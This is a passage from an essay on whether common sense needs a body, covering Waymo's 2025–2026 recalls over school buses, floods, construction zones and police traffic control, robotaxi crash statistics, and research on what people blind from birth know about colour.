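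The task is easier than the count makes it look, since one general rule can cover many pairs. "Ignore pictures of signs" would cover billboards, bus adverts and T-shirts. But this rule is hard to apply because a real stop sign is also a flat design on a surface. Lidar and maps can help, but neither can establish for certain whether a temporary sign that somebody put out this morning is real.

### Signs that people hold

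Crossing guards and road workers hold up stop signs that drivers have to obey, so it would be a bad response to the T-shirt videos to make robotaxis ignore any stop sign a person is wearing or holding. A robotaxi that ignored a crossing guard could hit a child, while stopping for a T-shirt usually only wastes time.

A rule to ignore signs on vehicles would fail for a similar reason, since American school buses have a stop sign that swings out when children get on or off. Under a narrower rule, the car could obey signs in people's hands and ignore signs on their clothes. This would work for Carr and the crossing guard, but the car would also stop for someone carrying an old stop sign home from a flea market.

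Sometimes a driver should follow a construction worker's gesture rather than the stop sign the worker is holding. Futurism described a video of a Waymo car that halted in front of a worker and did not turn left, although the worker was waving it through with one arm while a stop sign faced the car. The cause is unclear, but a human driver would probably have followed the wave. Cars can also fail to stop when they should. Tesla warns in its manual that one of its features may or may not stop for temporary stop signs at construction sites.

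| Where the stop sign is | What it is doing there | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| On a post at a junction | Controlling traffic | Stop, then go when the way is clear |
| In a crossing guard's raised hand | Holding traffic for people to cross | Wait until the guard lowers it |
| On a billboard about school buses | Reminding drivers of a rule | Keep going |
| On a T-shirt | Decorating a shirt | Keep going, but watch the person |
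| In the back of a truck | Travelling to wherever someone will install it | Keep going |

### Knowing what a sign is for

The knowledge in the middle column distinguishes the cases, and most of it is social. A stop sign is an instruction because someone with the authority to direct traffic put it there for the drivers who would see it. A driver who understands this doesn't need a separate rule for stop signs on T-shirts. Understanding the truck carrying traffic lights also requires some physical knowledge, such as the fact that cargo moves with the vehicle carrying it.

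People learn what stop signs are for mostly through words, from parents, driving instructors and handbooks. This counts against the view that this kind of common sense needs a body. So does the fact that the Tesla and the robotaxis had bodies and had passed many stop signs. Driving had given their makers plenty of data on what signs look like and where cars stop, but the purpose of a sign isn't visible in the image.

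Dreyfus could reply that a handbook states the rule but not every situation where it doesn't apply, and that people recognise those situations because they grew up among others who make rules, break them and joke about them. On this view, a T-shirt is obviously a joke to anyone who has lived with people who wear them. But this is an argument for living in a society, and a body matters to it only if there is no other way to learn how people behave. People have written a great deal about signs, jokes and crossing guards, which is why Elhafsi and colleagues proposed using a language model to spot semantic anomalies and tried it on simulated versions of the billboard and the truck.

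Such a model would still depend on information from the car's cameras and software. To interpret the construction worker's signal, it would need information about his arm's movement and direction, and whether he was looking at the car. Having a body may help people read such gestures, since they make the same ones themselves.

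## Closed lanes, flooded roads and police directions: Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis have also mishandled school buses, floodwater, roadworks and police officers, and the evidence here is better than a stranger's video. A company that finds a safety defect in the US has to file a report with NHTSA that describes the defect, how it came to light and the remedy. Waymo filed five such reports about unusual road scenes between December 2025 and November 2026. (It had filed another in May 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), about software from before November 2024.)

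Waymo wrote the reports itself, and they are short, but they help distinguish failures that look the same to a bystander. A car that drives into a closed lane may have failed to recognise the closure, or it may have recognised it and prioritised something else. When a police officer is directing traffic, the car may fail to retain an instruction or misinterpret what the officer wants.

### Stopped school buses

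Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 similar cases. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

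The cars had detected the buses. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped or were stopping "would proceed again before the school bus had deactivated its flashing lights". The cause was a feature that keeps the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", a group that includes school buses. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind or beside a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to let the bus through.

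Judging by Waymo's account, the software misjudged what the bus was about to do, then gave getting out of its way priority over staying still. Most people know that a school bus with its lights flashing is waiting for children, so a car that stays still isn't delaying it. They also know that a delayed bus matters less than an injured child. Waymo's remedy corrected the priorities. The company mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't say whether it also corrected the prediction.

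Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. By 1 December, Austin had issued its 20th citation of the school year to Waymo, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterward. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

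The cars may have had more than one fault from the start. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour in its report, while schools in Austin and Atlanta had counted a combined 26 illegal passes by early December. If several faults can each make a car pass a stopped bus, fixing one won't prevent the passes caused by the others.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, Waymo says the defect affects faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable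 flooded lane".

So the software recognised at least a possible hazard, but its response was too weak. Waymo doesn't explain why. The software may have put too little weight on the danger of deep water compared with the danger of stopping on a fast road. It may also have been unable to tell how deep the water was.

Slowing down is a sensible response to most things a car is unsure about. It gives the sensors more time, and it makes any collision less severe. Water is different because a car can float. As a rough guide, treat a car as a sealed box with a mass of 2,000 kilograms and a base of 8 square metres. It floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as it does, which happens at a depth above the floor of

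2,000 / (1,000 × 8) = 0.25 metres,

where 1,000 is the mass in kilograms of a cubic metre of water. Once the tyres lose their grip, the brakes and steering are useless at any speed. A real car leaks, which delays floating, but a current can push it sideways before it floats.

Someone who has waded across a stream knows how hard moving water pushes. The body teaches this kind of physical knowledge well, although people who have it still drive into floods. People can also write it down, as in the calculation. Waymo's cars carry detailed maps, so if a map records the height of the road, software could in principle compare that with the height of the water's surface to estimate the depth. Waymo hasn't said whether its software attempts this.

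On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

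### Ramp signs and rows of cones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into freeway roadworks at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of these events and covers 3,871 cars.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into a construction zone. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo blames this on "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", on failing to recognise the construction zone, or on both. It doesn't say how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

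In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride in May that ended with police chasing the car. He recalled lanes merging, construction signs and flashing lights, and said the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

The two causes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that a planner gives each path a cost and picks the cheapest. Staying in a crowded open lane costs 3, because of the nearby traffic. Moving into the empty lane behind the cones costs

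p × w,

where p is the probability the software assigns to the lane being closed, and w is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. (The numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published its method.)

| What went wrong | p | w | Cost of the closed lane | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 20 | 19 | Open lane |
| The software barely recognises the closure | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Closed lane |
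| The software recognises it but ranks it too low | 0.95 | 2 | 1.9 | Closed lane |

Both of the bad cases would look the same to an observer, who would see a car drive between the cones, but engineers with access to the software can check p and w separately. Waymo's remedy addressed both. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever the car might already be inside a zone. Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car in that position, and improved its methods for keeping cars out of planned closures.

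People also take clues from other drivers, which the invented planner does not. If traffic is crawling in one lane while the next is empty, most drivers assume that the others know of a reason to avoid the empty lane. A planner that treats other vehicles only as obstacles will prefer that lane because it is empty.

### More closed lanes after the update

Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the new software four days later. It added freeway trips in Austin in September. Its cars then made the same kind of mistake again, and Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

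These incidents led to recall 26E086, which Waymo filed on 19 November along with a second recall about police directions. Each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo said the defect may cause a car, in unusual circumstances, to enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). That description doesn't include the cause, which could again be recognition or ranking, or could be something the June update introduced.

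Closed freeway lanes don't fit Koopman's picture of an endless supply of new surprises very well. By October, Waymo had met the problem 13 times, studied it and changed its software, and its cars still drove into closed lanes. Crews close lanes with cones, barrels, signs, parked trucks and patrol cars, and they change the layout during the night, so an update that handles one arrangement may not handle the next. Similarly, Alcorn's network learned to recognize one upturned bus without learning to recognize upturned buses in general.

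### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On or around 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Accounts of the date conflict. Rivers places the event a day after three other Waymo cars drove into roadworks, which would make it 10 November if those were the three incidents of 9 November.

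The police were carrying out what Californians call a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This empties the road ahead, and a crew can then remove debris or clear an accident.

Suppose the debris is 4 miles ahead of the point where the police start weaving. Traffic already past them is moving at 60 miles per hour, so the last of it passes the debris after 4 minutes. The patrol cars, at 20 miles per hour, take 12 minutes to get there, which gives the crew 8 minutes of empty road. A car that slips past the police after 4 minutes and drives at 60 miles per hour has about 2.7 miles to go, so it reaches a crew that isn't expecting it and has been on the road for less than 3 minutes.

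Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first came across one. He was confused, but he saw police swerving in front of him with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. This closely fits Brachman and Levesque's definition of common sense. Something odd interrupted a routine drive, he had no rule for it, and he used general knowledge about police to choose a safe response without needing to know what was further up the road.

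Waymo hasn't published an explanation of what its software did. The software most likely failed to work out what the police intended. A patrol car that weaves from lane to lane leaves a gap on one side and then on the other. Software that detects a slow vehicle and a gap may treat this as ordinary overtaking, and giving emergency vehicles plenty of room could even make it more likely to go round. But the software could also have failed to identify the patrol cars, or identified them but given them too low a priority. We would need the car's records to know which happened.

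Hogan argues that much of driving is social: people wave each other on, watch faces and make up temporary rules when the lights fail. He expects companies to deal with such cases one recall at a time, and compares this to how a person eventually comes to handle them. That comparison favours the robotaxi, because Hogan responded correctly to his first traffic break.

### California's freeway restriction

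On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department made the decision public the following week. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people and equipment were present.

It cited two recent events: the attempt to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280, and the entry of three robotaxis into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The three entries are probably the three incidents of 9 November in the recall. CBS News treats them as a single event, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the cars went in on separate occasions. If three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, that is weaker evidence of a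 widespread problem than three mistakes at different sites, but it also means that the other two didn't get a timely warning after the first car's mistake.

The department pointed out that these events came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May events. It has set no date for reviewing the ban, but will do so once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

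Waymo said that the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume. It kept testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country, and by the end of November 2026 it had neither resumed them nor released a remedy for the closed-lane recall. It continued its service on ordinary streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week.

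### An officer hidden by traffic

The second November recall, 26E087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a mocking, second-hand report on the car site AutoSpies, gives the fullest account of Waymo's filing. On 8 May 2026, an officer at a junction signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

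A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in the same month seems to describe the same event, though the published copy leaves out the day. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a driverless Jaguar was travelling west in Austin at 10:01 a.m. when it came to a junction where police were directing traffic. It stopped, and set off once the crossing traffic had cleared. A southbound car entered the junction at an officer's direction. The Jaguar slowed to give way, but the front corners of the two cars collided. The Jaguar was travelling at 8 miles per hour. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars had to be towed.

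The crash report doesn't mention that an officer had stopped the Jaguar, or that the car lost sight of him, so from the report alone the crash looks like an ordinary failure to give way. According to the later account, the car interpreted the officer's signal correctly and obeyed it, but didn't keep it in memory and stopped acting on it when he was out of view.

Babies expect a hidden object to go on existing, as Mitchell noted. The car needed a slightly different expectation, that an instruction still applies when the person who gave it is hidden. That takes some social knowledge, since an officer's "stop" lasts until the officer cancels it, even if a passing lorry blocks the officer from view.

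Software can represent this without much difficulty. Suppose that officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average and that a hold is equally likely to end at any moment. If the car last saw the signal t seconds ago, the probability that it still applies is

P = e^(−t/30).

After 3 seconds, the probability is about 90 per cent. A car that does this calculation stays where it is, while one that relies only on what it can see at each moment behaves as if the probability had fallen to zero. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software worked in either of these ways. It may have kept a record of the signal but given it too little weight against a junction that looked empty.

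The empty junction was also misleading. Officers often stop one stream of traffic to let another through. If the two reports describe the same crash, an officer had just called the southbound car forward. A person would normally look for the officer again before moving. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, six months after the crash.

### Which failures the filings establish

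Waymo's explanations are most definite for the school bus and Phoenix ramp cases. In the other cases, we have to infer the cause from what the car did.

| Case | What Waymo states | What may have failed, by inference |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | The car judged that it was blocking the bus and moved off | Predicting the bus's intentions, then ranking |
| Flooded road | The car detected the water, slowed and went on | Ranking the danger, or judging the depth |
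| Phoenix ramps | The car did not recognise closure signs | No further inference needed |
| Bay Area cones | The car put other hazards first, did not recognise the zone, or both | Which cause applied to which car |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | The car may enter a closed lane and stay in it | Unknown |
| Officer on 8 May | The car stopped, lost sight of the officer and moved | Remembering the instruction, or ranking it |
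| Interstate 280 | No published cause | Inferring what the police wanted |

The Phoenix ramps are the only clear case in which the cars failed to recognise something. This matters for the argument about bodies because more sensor data would most obviously improve recognition. Like the robotaxis that hit the towed pickup, these cars often had the relevant object in view but mishandled what it implied. As with the pictured stop signs, they mostly lacked knowledge of other people's purposes. The flood is the only case where physical experience would be an obvious help.

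### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo answers criticism of these incidents with its crash record. In December 2025, it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In late 2025, it also claimed a fivefold reduction in crashes with any injury, or 80 per cent fewer. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver, and it claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, or about 92 per cent fewer, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Rivers cites a newer claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

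All of these numbers come from Waymo. NPR reports that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. This outside scrutiny is useful, but journalists did the analyses, and they were not peer reviewed. Outsiders can also examine individual crashes because companies must report them to NHTSA, as Waymo did for the one in Austin, though Waymo writes its own reports.

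The hardest part is choosing which human drivers to compare Waymo with. Crash rates vary by city and by type of road, so a national average would be misleading for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable human benchmarks. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, because police or hospitals usually learn of them.

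Serious crashes are also rare enough for chance to matter. Suppose that human drivers would have had 39 serious crashes over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet had 3. That is a 13-fold reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fleet's true average runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 77 to 98 per cent. Even a 77 per cent reduction would be a large improvement.

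The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At Liu and Feng's figure of about 100 million miles per fatal event, a car as safe as a human driver would have about 1.7 of them in 170 million miles. It would have none at all with a probability of

e^(−1.7) ≈ 18 per cent.

Even a perfect record over that distance could therefore be luck. Waymo's strongest evidence is about injuries, where there are more events to count.

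### Fewer crashes and stranger mistakes

A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still be worse than people in unusual scenes, because those scenes make up so few of the miles. Xu and colleagues searched driving logs and identified about 0.03 per cent of miles as unusual. Suppose that share applies, and that human drivers crash ten times as often per mile in unusual scenes as in ordinary ones. A robotaxi that crashed a tenth as often as people in ordinary driving, but ten times as often as people in unusual scenes, would still have about 87 per cent fewer crashes per mile overall.

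| Crashes per million miles | Ordinary miles (99.97%) | Unusual miles (0.03%) | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Robotaxi | 0.1 | 100 | 0.13 |

The robotaxi has 87 per cent fewer crashes overall, although a passenger would be much safer with a human driver when something odd happened. Much of its advantage in ordinary driving has little to do with common sense. It doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once.

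The result depends on unusual scenes being very rare. If they made up 1 per cent of miles, the same robotaxi would crash about as often as the human driver. TNW objects that construction zones are common on American freeways, so rarity can't fully explain Waymo's record.

A second part of the explanation is that most of these mistakes don't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from passing school buses or from entering closed lanes in the autumn. It points out that a car driving past a stopped bus can still detect a child and brake. Avoiding solid objects and understanding a scene are partly separate abilities, and Waymo's cars are much better at the first, though not infallible. In January 2026, one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators are still examining the case.

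A crash rate therefore leaves out most of the behaviour in the recalls. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault over about seven weeks, when its fleet was driving some 2 million miles a week. That is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles, though police and cameras don't catch every offence. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't include the figure, so it is hard to say whether the cars did so more often.

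Cars that share software can also make the same mistake at around the same time. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually gets it right, but on 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area. A road crew faces a different risk when several robotaxis make this mistake in one night than when one human driver makes it in a year, even if the national yearly totals are the same.

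## What people blind from birth know about colour and appearance

Researchers can't test whether a person without a body would acquire common sense, but they can compare what people born without one of the senses know with what other people know. Colour is especially useful for this because only sight can detect it. A blind person can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, but can learn that it is red only from someone else. If people blind from birth understand colour, they must have learned through language much of what sighted people learn by seeing.

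Experiments since the 1980s have mostly counted against the philosopher John Locke's expectation that language would fail to teach blind people about colour, although they have also found a large gap in what blind people know about the colours of particular things. Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might believe that the word described how the petals felt.

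### How blind children use "look" and "see"

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how blind children understand words for seeing. When asked to "look up", the blind children reached up and explored the space above them with their hands, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*. Sighted children turned their heads upwards, even when blindfolded.

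One blind child distinguished between "look" and "touch". When asked to look at an object, she ran her hands all over it, but when asked to touch it, she only tapped or banged it. She seems to have taken "look" to mean finding out about something with the sense she normally used for that.

Landau and Gleitman also worked with Kelli, a blind four-year-old who understood that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. She knew that milk was white and that her dog was golden.

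Blind adults know a lot about how visual verbs differ in meaning. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, compared how 25 blind and 22 sighted people understood verbs for seeing, touching, and giving off light or sound. The two groups gave almost identical judgments of which verbs were similar in meaning. For example, both groups treated staring as intense and prolonged but peeking as brief, and distinguished a flash from a steady glow.

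However, blind people may know these distinctions from their other senses. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that sounds can also be intense or steady, and that staring takes effort and attention, which blind people have also felt. They call this "remapping" a visual idea onto another sense. Colour is harder to remap, although Locke wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

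### Sorting animals by shape, texture and colour

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles three times, once each by the animals' shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers then measured how closely the two groups' piles matched, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relation.

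The same experiment tested two explanations of how language teaches blind people about appearance. The first is that people remember descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". The second is that they infer appearance from other knowledge. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings without hearing anyone describe a robin.

If blind people mostly remember descriptions, they should know most about the features that are easiest to put into words. To measure this, the researchers asked people to name their piles and calculated Simpson's Diversity Index for the words that sighted people used:

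D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the total number of words given and nᵢ is the number of times people gave word i. D is the probability that two of the words, picked at random, are the same. If 15 of 20 people said "grey" and 5 said "silver", D would be (15 × 14 + 5 × 4) / (20 × 19), or about 0.61.

| Feature | Match between blind and sighted groups | How consistently sighted people named it (D) |
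|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The results were the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. The groups disagreed most about colour, even though it was the easiest feature to name. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, while the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

Blind participants' mistakes suggest they were inferring their answers. Between 30 and 50 per cent said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 63 per cent chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Inference sometimes gave blind people the better answer. More than half said, correctly, that sharks have scales,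 while most sighted people said they have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

Blind and sighted people both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently ranked bears as larger than cows. Blind people had formed a good general picture of the animals from language, but it lacked many details.

### Do people mention colours often enough?

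The experiment measured how easily people can name colours when asked, not how often they mention them. Few people mention that crows are black, for example. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to Kim's group on this point in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If sighted people rarely mention an animal's colour, blind people could rely heavily on descriptions and still not know the colour.

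In another reply, Lewis and colleagues challenged the evidence for inference. According to *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024), they used a program that represents each word by the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Its measures of similarity between words predicted both groups' judgments of the animals, though less well for colour than for shape. The program had no separate mechanism for reasoning from "bird" to "feathers", so blind people might have picked up some of the same patterns from hearing which words go together.

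Blind participants may also have known less about animals in general. They rated the animals as less familiar than sighted participants did, and agreed less with sighted participants about what animals eat, which doesn't depend on appearance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people in industrial societies know little about animals, and that blind and sighted people might agree more about things that matter in their daily lives.

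### Colours that have a purpose

The evidence that blind people infer facts about colour is stronger when nobody could have told them the answer. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people how likely it was that two things of the same kind would have the same colour. Both groups thought that two natural objects, such as lemons, would probably match, but that two cars might well not. They also expected two stop signs to match, because a stop sign's colour helps it work.

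The researchers then asked about invented objects, whose colours no one had ever described. Blind and sighted people again gave very similar answers. Blind people had been somewhat less confident than sighted people that real natural objects of the same kind would match in colour, but this difference disappeared with the invented objects.

The blind participants were much less reliable on individual colour facts. Only about half of them said that bananas are yellow, while all the sighted participants did (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). Most blind people do know that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned by being told.

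Hauptman's group tested whether people can work out how colourful an object is from what it is for. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to estimate the number of colours on 60 manufactured objects, arranged in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Other people had rated how much having many colours would help each object do its job.

Those ratings predicted the blind group's estimates about as well as the sighted group's, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. But the groups explained their answers differently. A sighted person said of fairy-tale books, "The ones we own are colorful", while a blind person said that they are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Sighted people still agreed more with one another than with blind people, probably because they could remember real books.

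Together, these studies suggest that blind people learn about appearance mainly by inference, and rely on remembered descriptions for facts they can't infer. But inference also depends on language. Someone has to tell a blind child that a robin is a bird, and that children like bright colours, before the child can draw conclusions from those facts.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. Brachman and Levesque's definition of common sense requires using knowledge as well as having it.

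### What brain scans add

Blind and sighted people can give the same answer using different parts of the brain. Ostarek and Bottini describe an experiment in which both groups compared colour words while their brains were scanned. In sighted people, activity in V4, a part of the visual cortex that processes colour, reflected how similar the colours were. In blind people, activity in areas near the temple that are associated with language reflected this similarity.

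In a second experiment, which used the colours of fruits and vegetables, both blind and sighted people encoded colour in a language-related area, and sighted people also encoded it in V4. Sighted people may therefore have both visual and more abstract knowledge of colour, while blind people have only the more abstract kind.

However, blind people's brains don't seem to treat visual ideas as purely abstract. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which blind people's brains responded differently to "rainbow", which they can't perceive, than to either "freedom", which nobody can perceive, or "rain", which they can feel and hear.

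Some differences in knowledge leave the brain's general organisation unchanged. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) found that people born blind judged the similarity of birds differently from sighted people, but their brains still had areas specialised for living things. Brain scans can't show whether an area is needed for understanding, because activity there might be only a side effect. Activity in a blind person's "visual" areas is also hard to interpret, because these areas can come to process touch and sound.

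### Whether understanding needs sensory simulation

The scans are relevant to a wider dispute about how people understand words. When people hear "kick", parts of the brain that control leg movements often become active, and words for visible things can activate visual areas. Psychologists call this sensorimotor simulation. The dispute is about whether it is necessary for understanding a word, helps without being necessary, or makes no difference.

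Ostarek and Bottini argue that many experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. In one common design, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, then look at a picture of an eagle. They recognise it faster if its wings are spread. They may have pictured a flying eagle as they read, or they may have stored in some abstract form the fact that it was flying, which would help just as much.

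A better test is to study people who can't perform the simulation. In most studies, people born without hands understand and remember hand actions about as well as anyone else. They can't be simulating movements of hands they never had, but they might be using visual memories. People blind from birth have no visual memories of colour, yet some of them judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, placing red near orange and far from green. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that simulation isn't strictly necessary for understanding, though they note that their conclusion rests partly on brain scans.

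Brain injuries offer another test. A patient who loses colour vision may still say that grass is green. This could show that colour knowledge doesn't depend on colour vision, or only that the patient remembers that the words "grass" and "green" go together. The same ambiguity matters for language models.

To find out whether simulation helps when people can do it, researchers try to disrupt it. In one study, 205 people decided whether words named living things while doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The visual task interfered more with words whose meanings involved more visual experience. In another study, flickering visual noise made it harder to say whether a table is round but not whether it is furniture. Ostarek and Bottini think these results strongly suggest that visual processes help people retrieve visual knowledge. But noise did not reliably remove the eagle effect, so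 simulation may contribute less to understanding whole sentences.

Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, tested 25 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 25 sighted people. Participants memorised phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either on a table or behind their backs. Both groups remembered fewer "take" phrases with their hands behind them, as earlier studies had found. The researchers predicted that blind people would also remember fewer "see" phrases in that position, because they examine things by hand, but they remembered more. Posture made no clear difference to how many "see" phrases sighted people remembered. The hands therefore seem to have something to do with how blind people represent seeing.

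The evidence so far best fits the middle position, that simulation helps but isn't necessary. This counts against the idea that each concept needs its own sensory experience. It is compatible with Harnad's view, though, because he required direct sensory contact only for a basic set of words.

### What blindness can't test

A blind child has a body and uses it constantly. In *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child*, Landau, Spelke and Gleitman (1984) led a blind two-year-old along certain paths between objects in an unfamiliar layout. She could then find her own way between the same objects by routes she had never taken, so she had learned the layout by walking through it, without seeing it.

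Touch also gives blind people a basis for understanding descriptions. Someone who has handled balls and sticks can understand a description of a giraffe's long, thin neck. Blind people know least about things they rarely handle, as one would expect if touch matters. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2025), blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but not for objects they could pick up.

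Deaf people's knowledge of sound raises the same issue. Campbell and colleagues report that deaf people who had signed since birth could describe 95 per cent of the sounds in their study. But the researchers presented the sounds as vibrations, so the participants could use touch as well as what they had learned from other people.

Missing a sense may also make learning slower, even if people eventually catch up. Campbell and colleagues compared 36 blind toddlers with 72 sighted ones who had equally large vocabularies. Parents reported that the blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". Language can make up for missing experience only once a child knows enough of it, and sighted children can start by looking at what people are talking about.

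Blind people therefore show that a person can learn a great deal about the visible world without sight. It doesn't follow that a person could do without all the senses at once, because the remaining senses may make up for a missing one. Blind children also grow up among people who answer their questions and correct their mistakes. A text-only model is a more extreme test because it has none of the senses. In Hauptman's colour experiment, a text-only version of GPT-4 gave estimates that correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

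## What language models learn about the senses from text

Hauptman's group asked GPT-4 only how colourful objects are. Other researchers have had language models compare musical notes, tastes and colours, and rate thousands of words by how people experience them. The models' answers often match people's, though much more closely on some subjects than others.

### How word counts can carry colour

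Text contains information about how colours look because people write about things they have seen. Suppose someone collects ten sentences containing "red", ten containing "orange" and ten containing "blue", and counts how many mention a flame, a sunset or the sea. (These counts are invented.)
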